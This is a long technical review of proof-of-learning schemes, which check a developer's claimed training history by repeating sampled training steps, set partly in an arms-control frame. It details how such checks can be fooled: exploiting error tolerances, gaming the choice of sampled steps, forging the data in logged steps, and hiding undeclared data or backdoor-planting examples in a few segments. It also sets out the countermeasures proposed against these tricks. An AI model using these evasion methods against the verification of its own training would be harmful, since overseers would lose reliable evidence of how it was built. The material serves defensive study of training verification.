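Write g for the logged update, meaning the change from one checkpoint to the next, and g′ for the change the verifier gets by repeating the segment. Lemma 3 says that for any angle θ there is a number α such that the angle between g and g′ is at most θ whenever

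‖g − g′‖ < α × min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

The right-hand side replaces the fixed δ, so the verifier now allows an error in proportion to how far the weights moved. One distance check limits the difference in both length and direction.

With α = 1, the setting the paper tests, the difference between the two updates has to be shorter than either of them. The updates and their difference form a triangle, and the angle between the updates is opposite the shortest side, so it can't be more than 60 degrees. With α = 0.5 the limit is about 29 degrees, and with α = 0.1 about 6. Even 60 degrees is a strict limit in a space with 270,000 dimensions, one for each weight of the smaller test network, because two directions picked at random there are almost exactly at right angles.

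In the paper's test, the scaled tolerance rejected both Zhang and colleagues' forgeries and the new ones that exploited the fixed δ. To see whether it would also reject honest provers, Fang and colleagues trained a model honestly with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual, which makes the updates small and the tolerance tight. The honest training passed verification in all five runs.

They write that the scaled tolerance stops all current and past attacks. The experiment they report covers the forgeries that exploit the tolerance. It's harder to see how a stricter tolerance could help with the other weakness they found, that the verifier never repeats some steps. They also say that the repair is not provably optimal. The right α still depends on the prover's machine and software library, as δ did.

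The scaled tolerance may also conflict with the original scheme's practice of saving storage by keeping weights in 2 bytes instead of 4. The rounding error is proportional to the size of the weights, however small the update. For the smaller network, whose weight vector has a length of about 55, the error can reach roughly 0.027 in Euclidean distance. A fixed tolerance of several units would easily cover this, but a tolerance tied to the update might not late in training, when honest updates shrink.

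Newer designs for checking outsourced computation have also moved away from a single threshold. *TAO* (2025), which covers neural networks in general, gives each operation its own theoretical cap on how much rounding could change the result, along with a tighter threshold calibrated on measured errors. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) checks privacy-preserving training with the help of a sealed-off, tamper-resistant part of a processor. It adds up the discrepancies over all the steps it checks and aborts when the total exceeds a budget. A prover who stays just under the limit at every step therefore exceeds the budget, while honest runs use only a small part of it. The 2021 scheme keeps no such total, so it treats a proof that barely passes 200 checks the same as one that passes them comfortably.

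### Removing the noise

A verifier wouldn't need a tolerance if honest repetitions were identical to the last bit. In 2021 that looked unrealistic, because even the software's deterministic operations left large errors over a full run. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes an openly auditable language model, explains why such operations tend to fall short. They give the same result each time on the same machine, but a verifier with different equipment needs the stronger property of bitwise reproducibility, meaning identical results across different kinds of hardware.

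Several groups reported progress on making training steps repeatable in 2026. Outsiders can audit any step of Open-1B's pretraining, the main phase of its training, on Nvidia chips, Apple chips or ordinary processors. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) tested several generations of Nvidia chips systematically to work out how they round and in what order they add. This let them reproduce those chips' matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor, with an exact match in every case they tested. *CertiSum* (2026) reports a way of training in a 4-bit number format that gives identical results on AMD and Nvidia chips and is often faster than training in a common 16-bit format.

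These results remove the least secure part of the reproducibility assumption, the tolerance δ. With δ = 0, a forger has no slack to exploit and the verifier has no threshold to calibrate. The prover could also store a short hash of each checkpoint instead of the weights, which the 2021 scheme could not allow. But Hawkeye covers only matrix multiplication, which is one part of a training step. CertiSum requires the prover to train in a particular way, whereas the original scheme's great attraction was that developers could keep training as they liked. A government might be able to require a reproducible format, but someone whose model has already been stolen can't change how it was trained.

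### What makes a sample representative

Suppose the verifier has a perfect tolerance, so that it rejects every invalid update it repeats. Repeating every update in the log would still take too much computation. Fang and colleagues call a subset of the updates representative if it contains an invalid update whenever the log does. If every update in a representative subset passes this verifier's check, the log contains no invalid updates.

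The scheme assumes that a representative subset smaller than the whole log exists. This is trivially true, because if the log contains a false step, that step alone is representative, and if it contains none, any subset will do. The verifier has to find such a subset without knowing which steps are false, and with less work than checking every step.

A rule could manage this if the validity of some steps depended on the validity of others. Fang and colleagues suggest looking for updates that were essential to the run, or for updates that could not exist unless the earlier ones were right. Either way, the rule would have to depend on how updates relate to each other. Optimisation researchers have studied similar questions extensively, such as which training steps matter, but have not settled them.

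In the 2021 scheme, the verifier checks the Q largest updates in each epoch. This catches the big jump in a log that joins two unrelated runs, but the other steps can be false even if the largest ones are sound. The verifier repeats each checked segment from its own logged checkpoint, so a pass confirms only the link between two neighbouring checkpoints. It doesn't show how the run reached the first one, and false links elsewhere in the log wouldn't change the result.

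The prover also decides how large the updates are, because it writes the log. The verifier ranks the updates by size to choose which ones to check, so a forger who knows this rule can predict and influence the choice. In Fang and colleagues' tests, the verifier detected the forgery with this rule only if it checked more updates than it had said it would.

### Secret random checks

The alternative is for the verifier to pick steps at random after the prover has handed over the log. If a fraction f of the steps are false and every false step fails when checked, then n random checks catch at least one with probability

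1 − (1 − f)^n

With f = 1% and n = 300, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. Unlike the top-Q rule, random checking works even if the forger knows the formula, the number of checks and the tolerance, because the forger still can't tell which steps the verifier will pick.

The number of checks needed depends hardly at all on the length of the run:

| Share of steps that are false | Checks for a 95% chance of detection | Checks for a 99% chance |
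|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

If every step has a checkpoint, 299 checks cover 0.4% of a run of 78,000 steps, and a far smaller share of a run of ten million. Random checks don't require training to be divided into epochs, so they also suit large language models. Checking takes more computation if the prover saves few checkpoints. At one checkpoint per 100 steps, the 78,000-step run has only 780 segments, and checking 299 of them means repeating 38% of the training.

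Auditors of other computer systems have long relied on this kind of sampling. In *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues use it to let a customer confirm that an untrusted company still holds the customer's files. The customer challenges the company on randomly chosen blocks instead of downloading everything. Unlike a stored block, which is either intact or not, a training step on ordinary hardware is never reproduced quite exactly.

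The formula assumes that every false step fails when the verifier repeats it. If a false step fails only half the time, 300 checks catch the 1% forgery with a probability of about 78%. If it fails one time in ten, the probability is 26%, and if the tolerance is loose enough for false steps always to pass, no number of checks will catch the forgery. Random sampling can therefore fix the problem of an unrepresentative sample only if something else makes steps repeatable enough for false ones to fail.

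Running 300 checks also means that honest steps must rarely fail. If a single failure rejects a proof, they must fail less than about once in 30,000 tries to keep false rejections below 1%. The verifier has to raise the tolerance to achieve this, which makes false steps more likely to pass. It could instead allow a few failures. If honest steps fail once in 200 tries, the verifier has to allow five failures out of 300 to keep false rejections under 1%, and its chance of catching the 1% forgery drops from 95% to about 29%. It would still be almost certain to catch a forgery in which a tenth of the steps are false.

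Keeping the choice of steps secret until the prover has committed to the log matters as much as the number of checks, because a prover who knew the choice earlier could prepare only those steps. Su and colleagues show an efficient way to make the commitment. The prover publishes a short code computed from a tree of hashes over all its saved states, and later reveals only the states selected by the random draw. Anyone can check those states against the published code.

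Random checks are also poor at finding rare false steps, which is why Jia and colleagues preferred to check the largest updates. If only ten steps out of 78,000 are false, 300 random checks have a less than 4% chance of finding one. Using both rules together, as Jia and colleagues suggested, covers the single big jump and the log with many false steps, but a forger who needs only a few false steps of ordinary size could escape both. Whether a useful forgery can have so few false steps depends on how training works, not on how the checks are sampled. Liu and Sharma try to rule out such forgeries with a protocol meant to ensure that nobody can cheat in only a few places.

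## Whether a finished model pins down its training history

Zhang and colleagues and Fang and colleagues got forged transcripts past the 2021 scheme, but all of those transcripts contained false steps, meaning updates that honest training could not have produced. A verifier who repeated every step with a tight enough tolerance would have rejected them. But suppose a thief could start from the finished weights and, with little computation, build a transcript in which every step is genuine gradient descent. Repeating steps would never expose it, whatever the tolerance or sampling, because every step would be correct.

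Jia and colleagues call this stochastic spoofing. Fang and colleagues tried several methods, and none worked. As of the 2023 revision of their paper, they believed that no method existed for deep neural networks, but they could not prove it.

### Running training backwards

Jia and colleagues argue that a thief who works backwards from the finished weights has to do at least as much work as the original trainer. The reason lies in the update rule. An honest trainer who has W_{t−1} computes one gradient and gets W_t. A thief who has W_t and wants W_{t−1} has to solve

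W_{t−1} = W_t + η × gradient at W_{t−1}

The unknown weights appear on both sides of the update equation, because the gradient depends on them. So the thief has to guess the weights, compute the gradient there, check whether a forward step gives W_t, and adjust the guess. Each guess takes at least one gradient computation, the same as the original training step. Retracing T steps therefore takes at least as much computation as training for T steps.

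The argument compares one step back with one step forward, so it applies to a thief who retraces a path as long as the honest one. It doesn't cover a thief who finds a much shorter genuine path, or one who trains forwards from fresh random weights and uses the known final weights to choose the path.

Jia and colleagues conjecture that gradient computations play a role similar to one-way functions in cryptography, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist either, so the lack of a proof is not in itself a reason to reject the conjecture. But cryptographers trust their hash functions because many people have spent decades trying to break them, whereas few people have spent much time trying to reverse training. Designers of hash functions also remove any structure that an attacker could use. Gradient descent works only because the loss has structure,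 and a thief might be able to use that structure too.

### The cheapness assumption

Fang and colleagues turn the conjecture into a precise statement, which they call the cheapness assumption. Take all the valid transcripts that use a dataset D and end at the weights W_T. Honest training produces some of these more often than others, so it defines a probability distribution over them, and each transcript P has a cost C(P). Let F be any method that takes the data and the finished weights and returns a valid transcript. The assumption is that for every such F

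E[C(F(D, W_T))] ≥ E[C(P)]

where the right-hand side is the average cost of honest training. Both sides are averages because training is random.

A method for producing a valid transcript is c-cheap, for some c below 1, if its average cost is less than c times the average cost of an honest run. If an honest run costs $100 million on average, a 0.1-cheap method costs less than $10 million on average. The cheapness assumption is that no c-cheap method exists for any c below 1.

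Fang and colleagues could not prove this, but they proved two things about what a c-cheap method would look like. Suppose the compute used by honest runs has a standard deviation of 10% of the average, and a forger's method reliably uses half the average. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its mean, at most 4% of honest runs use so little compute (0.1² / 0.5²). The forger's transcripts would therefore all be of a kind that honest training rarely produces, and Fang and colleagues suggest that a verifier could use this as an extra warning sign. The second result is that someone who kept training honestly in the hope of such a low-compute run would need at least 27 runs, in the same example, for a two-thirds chance of getting one. That would take far more compute than a single honest run.

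These results don't rule out c-cheap methods. The warning sign would also be hard to use, because a verifier would need to know how much compute varies across honest training runs of the model, and the prover has usually trained it only once.

Proving the assumption runs into open problems in learning theory. For simple models the loss is convex, with a single lowest point that everyone reaches if they train for long enough. A thief could then train from scratch and get a genuine transcript that ends at the stolen weights. That would take as much computation as honest training, so it wouldn't count as a spoof, but the owner's transcript would no longer be distinctive. The loss of a deep network has many low points, and many paths lead to each. Nobody knows whether learning the location of one low point makes it easier to find a path there that takes little computation. A proof would have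 to cover every possible training method, including ones that nobody has invented.

Fang and colleagues also relate the problem to knowledge transfer, in which one model learns from another. Existing transfer methods mostly copy a model's behavior on ordinary inputs. A c-cheap method would have to meet a much stricter requirement, reproducing the original model's exact weights by training.

### How far apart honest runs end up

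A thief might not need a clever method if honest training tended to arrive at the same weights. To test this, Fang and colleagues compared copies of each network trained with different starting weights and data order, measuring 30 pairwise straight-line distances per network. Jia and colleagues had used the same kind of comparison to set their distance scale.

| | ResNet-20 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
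| Average distance between final weights | 71.5 | 58.1 |
| Length of the weight vector | 55.5 | 44.6 |
| Distance if the vectors were at right angles | 78.5 | 63.1 |

The last row follows from the second because two perpendicular vectors of equal length are 1.41 times that length apart. The measured distances correspond to angles of about 80 degrees, so the weights of two networks that differ only in their random choices are almost as unrelated as two random vectors.

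The paper backs this up with a statistical test of whether the true distance is zero. The test isn't very informative, because hardware noise alone makes the distance larger than zero. A better comparison is with the error from honestly repeating one training step, which for ResNet-20 was about 0.07, a thousandth of the distance between independent runs.

The distance between two models' weights overstates how different the models are. Reordering the units inside a network changes the list of weights without changing what the network computes, so two runs could learn much the same thing and still end with weights that are far apart. This doesn't help a thief whose transcript has to end at one exact set of weights.

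The experiment shows that honest retraining will not reproduce a stolen model, so a forger has to use the finished weights, but it leaves open whether doing so would work.

### What the failed attempts show

Fang and colleagues tested that separately, giving the forger the original training data, which a real thief might not have. They tried to steer genuine training towards the stolen weights by choosing which training examples to use, making up new data, and manipulating the optimiser's internal state. None of these methods produced a valid transcript with less computation than training required.

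To test whether the choice of examples could help, the researchers took a model at various stages of training and checked whether a single training step on any example in the training set would bring it closer to the stolen model. None did, either at the start or after 200 epochs. Because a batch's update is the average of its examples' updates, they concluded that choosing or reordering batches was unlikely to work.

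That is reasonable evidence, but it isn't conclusive. The update from one example can point slightly towards the target and still increase the distance to it, because most of its movement is in other directions. Averaging cancels some of that sideways movement, so a batch's update could end slightly closer to the target than the update from any single example in it. The test also covers only one step, and a successful path might have to move away from the target before approaching it.

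Fang and colleagues made up data that was meant both to train the model normally and to bring it closer to the stolen weights. Progress on one goal usually set back the other. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the goals incompatible, and that no set of experiments can cover every possible attack. They expect any successful method to come from advances in learning theory.

A valid forgery is much harder than the false-step forgeries, which take almost no computation. But the evidence comes from one team's experiments on two small image networks, and a cheat with more resources might try other methods.

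### The same weights from different data

A transcript can also be false about the data even if every checkpoint in it is real. A developer who has the complete log may want to hide that the model trained on a particular example. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that this is far easier than stealing a model, because the developer only has to change the steps that used the example, while a thief has to invent an entire history.

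Thudi and colleagues were studying machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. Privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR let people withdraw their data, and the strictest way to comply is to retrain the model without it. The researchers asked whether a proof-of-learning transcript could show that a developer had done this.

Their answer depends on what they call forgeability. One dataset forges another if, for any valid transcript that uses the second, a developer can keep all the checkpoints, swap in data from the first, and still have every step reproduce within the tolerance. They prove that this becomes likely when batches are large. Let σ² be the variance of the update from a single example, summed over all the weights. The update from a batch of b examples is an average, so its variance is only σ²/b. By Chebyshev's inequality, two batches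 drawn independently from the same source give updates within 2ε of each other with probability at least

(1 − σ²/(bε²))²

If σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 81% for batches of 1,000 and 98% for batches of 10,000. As batches grow, their updates approach the same average and carry less information about which examples were in them.

In a test on a small digit-recognition network, Thudi and colleagues replaced the data in some logged steps without retraining, and the largest batches gave errors of around one part in a million, not counting hardware noise. They conclude that neither the finished weights nor the sequence of checkpoints can prove that an example was absent from the training data. Only evidence about the procedure the developer actually ran could do that.

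The theorem applies only when both datasets come from the same source, a restriction that matters a great deal for arms control. It does not help a developer pass off a collection of software exploits as recipes, because the two kinds of text have different average updates no matter how large the batches are.

Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, applied the idea to membership inference, the attempt to work out from a model whether a given example was in its training data. If someone claims that an example was used, the developer can answer with an alternative transcript that omits it. They produced such transcripts for at least 98.8% of the training examples in a set of handwritten digits and 87.8% in a set of small colour pictures. They could not do this for outliers, meaning examples unlike the rest of the data, and they proved that it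 is impossible for linear models.

Such a transcript shows only that the developer could have produced the model without training on the example. Kong and colleagues claim only this, and argue that it is enough to raise reasonable doubt in court.

### Replies to data forging

In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023) seem to reach the opposite result. They give conditions that anyone can check efficiently at a given checkpoint, and prove that when these hold, no other set of examples produces exactly the same update. The conditions held at every checkpoint they sampled, including ones that the earlier method had judged forgeable. In a talk, Baluta called this the first provable way to settle copyright disputes over training data.

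The two sides disagree mainly about definitions. Thudi and colleagues ask whether different data can produce nearly the same update, while Baluta and colleagues ask whether it can produce exactly the same one. Baluta and colleagues argue that the difference matters because small errors grow during training into clearly different models. That holds when a verifier repeats a long stretch of the run, but in the 2021 scheme the verifier restarts each segment from a logged checkpoint, so errors have little time to grow.

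Demanding exact equality also rejects honest provers whose hardware differs from the verifier's. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, therefore asked whether the errors from forged batches could be small enough to pass as ordinary hardware noise. They measured the errors from honest recomputation on four small networks with 1,601 to 5.7 million weights. In ordinary 32-bit training, repeating a step gave errors of at most about one part in a million. When the forger had to replace every example in a batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times larger, so a verifier who knew the noise level would easily detect the forgery.

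The margin shrinks when the forger has to replace only one example. The error then ranged from ten to nearly 100,000 times the honest error, depending on the example and the stage of training, though in one low-precision format it was sometimes no larger. Suliman and colleagues found that the model's loss on the example explains much of this variation. An example that the model handles well contributes almost nothing to the update, so another such example can take its place. Early in training, or for an unusual example, the contribution is larger and harder to imitate. This probably also explains why Kong and colleagues failed with outliers.

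A developer who wants to hide an example has to replace it at every step that used it, including the early ones, but the verifier has to find one of those steps. Suppose a run of 78,000 steps used a picture once in each of 200 epochs. If every altered step fails when repeated, 300 random checks have about a 54% chance of finding at least one. If only the altered steps in the first 20 epochs fail, the chance is about 7%, but it returns to about 54% if the verifier makes all 300 checks in those epochs.

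Suliman and colleagues also show how easily a verifier can set the wrong tolerance. A verifier who calibrated it on one type of chip would have rejected honest transcripts from another type, whose errors were up to a hundred times larger. The honest errors they measured were also far smaller than the 0.07 that Jia and colleagues' measurements imply for one step of ResNet-20, so the margins they found may not carry over to other networks.

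Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, approach the question mathematically. They consider all possible data points whose update matches a given one to within ε, and ask how much of the space of possible data these points occupy. Under some smoothness conditions, the volume shrinks at least as fast as

ε^((d−r)/2)

where d is the number of values in a data point and r, which is smaller than d, counts the directions in which their method gets no grip on how the gradient changes. If d − r is 20, making ε ten times smaller shrinks the bound by a factor of ten billion. Someone picking data at random would practically never find a match.

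Dixit and colleagues recognise that forgers don't pick data at random, but argue that a forger would have to rely on highly unusual data points, which a statistical test on the logged batches could pick out. Thudi and colleagues, however, built their forged batches from ordinary training examples, which would pass such a test. Suliman and colleagues found that the errors in these forgeries were mostly too large to escape detection. A forger may therefore be unable to make the error small enough without using unusual data that the test could pick out. Nobody has proved that this holds for every forger, and Suliman and colleagues only conjecture that finding an exact match within the allowed range of data is computationally infeasible.

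### The claim "we did not train on X"

A transcript that passes verification within a tolerance shows that the declared data could have produced the checkpoints. This is weak evidence that the developer didn't use one particular ordinary photograph among millions, because other photographs would have had nearly the same effect. For the same reason, an accuser can't prove from the finished model that the developer did use it. Whoever bears the burden of proof is therefore likely to lose a dispute about a single typical example.

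The developer's position improves if X is large or distinctive, such as a library of software exploits. The theorem on forgeability does not apply to data from a different source, and the forgeries in these papers worked worst on unusual examples and when there was a lot of data to replace. Choi and colleagues also designed their tests to catch this kind of lie, one about a substantial fraction of the data. However, none of the forging experiments tried to disguise a whole category of data, so the developer's advantage here is inferred from smaller cases.

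Exact reproduction would make the evidence much stronger. Suliman and colleagues called a tolerance of zero unrealistic when the original hardware is unavailable, but the bit-exact training methods of 2026 weaken that objection for developers who adopt them. If the verifier allowed no tolerance, a developer who swapped the data in a logged step would have to find replacement data that reproduced the step exactly, and the verifier could use the conditions of Baluta and colleagues to check that no such data exists.

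A developer who has committed to the data for each training step can't swap examples after a complaint. But a developer who planned to deceive could have committed to a false batch, so the verifier still has to rerun training steps.

This applies only to the run in the transcript. If that run started from an existing model, X may already have influenced the starting weights, and the claim then depends on the chain of trust behind those weights.

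## Later schemes that set out to repair proof-of-learning

Forgers got past the 2021 scheme because the verifier had to accept small errors, repeated only some of the steps, and left the prover free to choose much of what went into the log. Several teams have since tried to close these gaps. Some repairs aim to stop any cheat with a feasible amount of computing power, while others aim to stop only those who cheat to save money.

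### Tying the order of the data to the data

A forger who can pick the starting weights, the examples and their order has a lot of room to steer a transcript towards a stolen model. Choi and colleagues take most of these choices away. The prover hashes every example in its dataset, joins the hashes to a 32-bit number of its own choosing, and hashes the result:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(d_a) ∘ s_rand)

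Here ∘ joins two codes end to end, and s_rand lets an honest developer repeat an experiment with different randomness. Public random-number generators then turn the seed s into the starting weights and the order of the data. The last examples in that order are not used for training, so the verifier has a held-out set that the prover did not pick.

The verifier recomputes the seed from the hashes and confirms that the starting weights match it. This check is much stricter than the KS test in the 2021 scheme, which shows only that the weights look random.

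Because the seed depends on the whole dataset, the developer must settle the dataset before the starting weights exist and can't tailor examples to those weights. Changing even one bit of one example afterwards gives a new seed, and so new starting weights and a new order of examples. This makes it much harder for a developer to keep its checkpoints and present a dataset without the disputed example, as Kong and colleagues had done. However, a developer who plans the lie before training can still derive the seed from the false dataset.

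A forger could also try many seeds, looking for one from which honest training ends at the stolen weights. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this has almost no chance of working. The units in a layer of 100 can be put in about 10^158 orders without changing what the model computes. Reordering the starting weights reorders the final weights in the same way. Since the random start favours no order, training is as likely to end near any reordered copy of the stolen model as near the stolen model itself. They assume that these copies are far apart. This is false for simple models that always train to the same point, and Choi and colleagues leave open exactly when it is true.

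### Signs that a model has just seen its data

The seed determines which examples belong to each segment, but the prover could still make up the checkpoints. The verifier therefore tests whether each checkpoint shows the temporary overfitting that the claimed data should cause. The memorisation score M(d, W) is the gap between the loss on held-out data and the loss on example d, and the verifier measures how it changes between neighbouring checkpoints:

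Δ(d, i) = M(d, W_i) − M(d, W_{i−1})

Examples from segment i should have a high Δ at checkpoint i. To test the claimed order, the verifier samples examples from the segment and counts how many have a Δ above the dataset's median. If the claim is false, each example has an even chance of being above the median, and 65 or more out of 100 would exceed it less than once in 500 tries.

A similar test looks for data that the prover skipped. The verifier finds the level of Δ that 10% of held-out examples fall below. Examples that the model trained on rarely fall below this level, while skipped examples should do so as often as held-out ones. So if the prover skipped a share κ of the segment, at least κ × 10% of the segment's examples should be below the level. If only 2% are, the prover can have skipped at most a fifth of the segment.

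Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on 8.8 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text. The run took 18,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 1,000. They also used three models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1 billion weights, because its developer, EleutherAI, publishes both the checkpoints and the exact data order.

In the GPT-2 run, memorisation of each segment peaked on average at the checkpoint immediately after it. The verifier could detect this pattern with a 1% sample of the data, and sometimes with 0.1%. Transcripts with made-up checkpoints did not show it. Over 20 random seeds, the test for skipped data consistently distinguished complete segments from those with missing data, even when the prover had left out only 5%.

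The effect gets clearer as models grow, which is encouraging for checking large ones. In the Pythia model with 70 million weights, it faded towards the end of training, and the test for skipped data gave no useful limit on the amount skipped. In the model with a billion weights, it lasted until the final checkpoints. These results don't establish how the effect behaves at a trillion weights, and Choi and colleagues call for studies of other designs and training recipes.

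The new tests take the verifier about 1.3% of the computation used in the original training. The verifier measures the loss on four samples, each the size of 1% of the data, and measuring a loss takes about a third of the computation of a training step. But the full protocol also re-runs every suspicious segment and some random ones. In the GPT-2 run, which had 18 segments, re-running three would bring the total to about 18%.

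### What the tests miss

The verifier can't test for memorisation of data it doesn't know about. When Choi and colleagues added undeclared text to one segment of the GPT-2 run, the memorisation test did not detect it. Re-execution did, because the recomputed weights were further from the logged ones than in honest repetitions. Re-execution detected 50% extra text of the same kind and 5% extra computer code.

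The verifier therefore has to pick the right segments to re-run. If the prover hides data throughout the run, re-running a few random segments should reveal it. If the prover hides a lot of data in a few segments, the weights change more there than in neighbouring segments. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest amount of hidden data in a small number of segments would escape both checks.

The paper lists other cheats that its protocol can't catch, such as training on small amounts of copyrighted text or on the few examples that might plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off). The protocol can also miss small direct changes to the weights. A prover might disguise larger changes by misreporting its settings, or combine several kinds of cheating so that each hides the others.

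The seed also requires the prover to have all its data before training starts, or at least to receive it in large batches. This rules out reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its training data as it goes by attempting tasks. The gap is serious because reinforcement learning has become a major stage in training the most capable models.

The verifier also needs access to the data, the weights and hardware that can repeat the run. Choi and colleagues suggest that the prover could rerun a chosen segment on its own machines and save checkpoints more often. The verifier would then apply the same protocol to that segment, and the two would continue with smaller segments until one was small enough for the verifier to rerun.

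Choi and colleagues base their claim to catch all attacks known in 2023 partly on experiments and partly on argument. They ran the tests on transcripts with made-up checkpoints, but not on forgeries that relied on chosen starting weights or made-up data, because the seed should make those impossible. Their definition of a valid protocol requires it to catch every feasible cheat, but neither the experiments nor the argument covers them all.

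Su and colleagues, who propose a rival scheme, tested a version of the memorisation check against a provider who knew the rule and steered a model towards a few chosen wrong answers. The attack succeeded for 86% of the targets, the same rate as with no check. Their version scored segments of only 10 steps and left out the replays, so the test does not show that the whole protocol is broken.

### Exact repetition

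Choi and colleagues keep a tolerance for hardware noise, scaled to the size of the update as in Fang and colleagues' repair. Other researchers have tried to remove the noise. In one method, the trainer records how its chip rounded its results. Suppose two chips compute the same sum as 2.4999 and 2.5001 and then round to a whole number. One gets 2 and the other 3, and the difference spreads through the later steps. If the trainer logged that it rounded down, the verifier rounds down too, and both continue from 2.

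The record is large because a training step contains an enormous number of rounded results. Su and colleagues estimate that this method needs 4.75 times as much additional computation as their own scheme and about 1,150 times as much storage, but their estimate is for a case that suits their scheme. They trained only 24.9 million of the roughly 4 billion weights in the language model Qwen3-4B, so their checkpoints were small, while the rounding record has to cover the whole model. Training every weight would have made their checkpoints about 160 times larger, which would cut the storage gap to roughly sevenfold if the rounding record stayed the same size.

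The bit-exact methods of 2026, such as Open-1B's, need no rounding record.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) claim in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* to remove the tolerance more simply. A public rule gives the prover a random seed, which fixes the batches, so the prover and the verifier should get exactly the same weights. The verifier only has to compare hashes. This treats the choice of batches as the source of the disagreement, but the 2021 log already recorded the batches, and honest repetitions still differed because of the hardware.

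In a footnote, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that different machines may round differently, and suggest using high precision with a very low tolerance. They report running their experiments on a single computer, which would not reveal the problem. Their protocol needs exact repetition, which the seed alone doesn't provide.

### Recovering the data from the checkpoints

Chang and colleagues wrote that nobody had fixed the weakness in schemes based on re-execution. They did not discuss the tests that Choi and colleagues claimed would catch the same forgeries. They also broke provenance-of-training, a scheme that checks six statistical properties using only the checkpoints. The scheme assumes that a forger has only a small part of the training data, and their attack dropped that assumption. In their test, an honest transcript and a forged one that took less computation to make scored the same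 on five of the six properties, and the forgery scored better on the sixth.

They blamed such failures on designers who rely on intuition about which signs separate honest transcripts from forged ones. Their alternative starts from a formal model of the forger, who has the stolen model, all the training data and every detail of the original method, including its random seeds. They make two assumptions about what this forger can't do:

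- The forger can't find a training method that reaches the stolen weights with less computation than honest training, unless the method itself makes use of those weights.
- The forger can't find data that produces a chosen update with less computation than one training step, unless the method's output hardly depends on the data.

Any cheaper forgery must then either manipulate the training method or fabricate the data. Chang and colleagues analyse manipulated methods with mutual information, written I(D; T), which measures how much the training data D reveals about the sequence of checkpoints T. Each checkpoint depends only on the previous one, the new batch and the hardware noise. The noise has nothing to do with the data, so its contribution cancels out, leaving

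I(D; T) = Σ H(update | current weights)

where H is the entropy, or unpredictability, of each update to someone who doesn't know the batch. An honest update varies a lot with the batch. A forged one has to bring the model closer to the stolen weights whatever the batch is, so it varies less. An honest transcript should therefore have more mutual information with its data than a forged one.

The theorem depends heavily on its two assumptions. They resemble the assumption about how much computation forgery takes, which Fang and colleagues could not prove. The forger's updates are less varied because the model of the forger requires it, and the theorem gives no figure for how large the difference should be.

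Nobody can measure mutual information directly for sequences with millions of weights per checkpoint, so Chang and colleagues use a substitute. If the checkpoints contain a lot of information about real training data, a verifier should be able to recover something like that data from them. The verifier takes a stretch of the transcript and adjusts a small set of synthetic images until training on them with the prover's stated method follows nearly the same path as the logged checkpoints. It then trains three new models on the synthetic images alone and measures their accuracy on real test images. If several parties claim the same model, the party whose synthetic images give the highest accuracy wins. The prover does not have to hand over its training data.

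Chang and colleagues tested this with three networks on two sets of small photographs, one with 10 classes and one with 100. In each case, they compared the honest transcript with seven forgeries. The table gives the accuracy for the honest transcript divided by the accuracy for the best forgery, so the verifier picks correctly when the figure is above 1. The smallest, middle and largest synthetic sets had 10, 100 and 500 images for the 10-class task, and 100, 500 and 1,000 for the 100-class task.

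| | Smallest set | Middle set | Largest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network, 10 classes | 0.60 | 0.54 | 1.19 |
| ResNet-18, 10 classes | 0.81 | 0.87 | 1.07 |
| ResNet-34, 10 classes | no result | 0.94 | 1.09 |
| Three-layer network, 100 classes | 0.94 | 1.13 | 1.17 |
| ResNet-18, 100 classes | 1.07 | 1.16 | 1.30 |
| ResNet-34, 100 classes | no result | 1.26 | 1.41 |

The honest transcript won in all six cases with the largest synthetic set. (The paper elsewhere gives 1.16 instead of 1.30 for one of them, which doesn't change the winner.) With smaller sets, a forgery often won, and a court that had used 100 images on the 10-class task would have awarded all three models to a thief. The margins in the last column are larger on the more complex task, which Chang and colleagues take as a good sign for commercial models. But the narrowest margin is only 7%, and the verifier has to choose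 the size of the synthetic set before knowing who is honest.

An inspector with only one transcript can't use the method as it stands, because the accuracy depends on the network, the task and the number of synthetic images, and so has no natural pass mark. The inspector could train reference models to find out what honest transcripts usually score, but that would add a lot of computation, and nobody has shown that the scores would be stable enough to set a pass mark.

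The method is also a poor test of whether a developer used undeclared data, since a run that mixed forbidden data into a large declared dataset would still contain plenty of information about the declared part. Chang and colleagues list large language models as an open problem as well, because most techniques for making synthetic data work on images and the computation would be heavy.

### Making cheating a bad bet

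Zhao and colleagues design a system in which anyone can train models for pay, with a blockchain (a shared public ledger) handling the payments. Instead of trying to catch every cheat, they aim for what they call incentive security, meaning that an honest prover should expect to earn strictly more than a dishonest one.

The prover divides the run into stages and publishes a hash of the weights after each. The verifier picks a few stages at random and repeats them. The run's seed comes from a hash of the latest ledger entry and the prover's identity, so nobody can prepare the training in advance or pass off someone else's run as their own.

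If the reward is twice the cost of honest training, a prover who skips a tenth of the stages saves 5% of the reward. A single random check catches the prover 10% of the time, and a caught prover loses the whole reward, so on average cheating earns less than honest training. Zhao and colleagues prove general versions of this result, which also cover provers who race each other for the reward. With this reward, 1,000 stages and no rivals, their theorem guarantees that honest training is more profitable than cheating if the verifier checks 16 stages. If a cheating prover who is caught also forfeits a deposit as large as the reward, one check is enough.

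The scheme can use so few checks because it only has to make cheating unprofitable. A prover who skips a tenth of the stages still passes one check 90% of the time and 16 checks about 19% of the time. That may be enough for someone buying cheap computing, since few providers will choose to lose money, but a verifier who needs to know whether this particular prover cheated learns much less.

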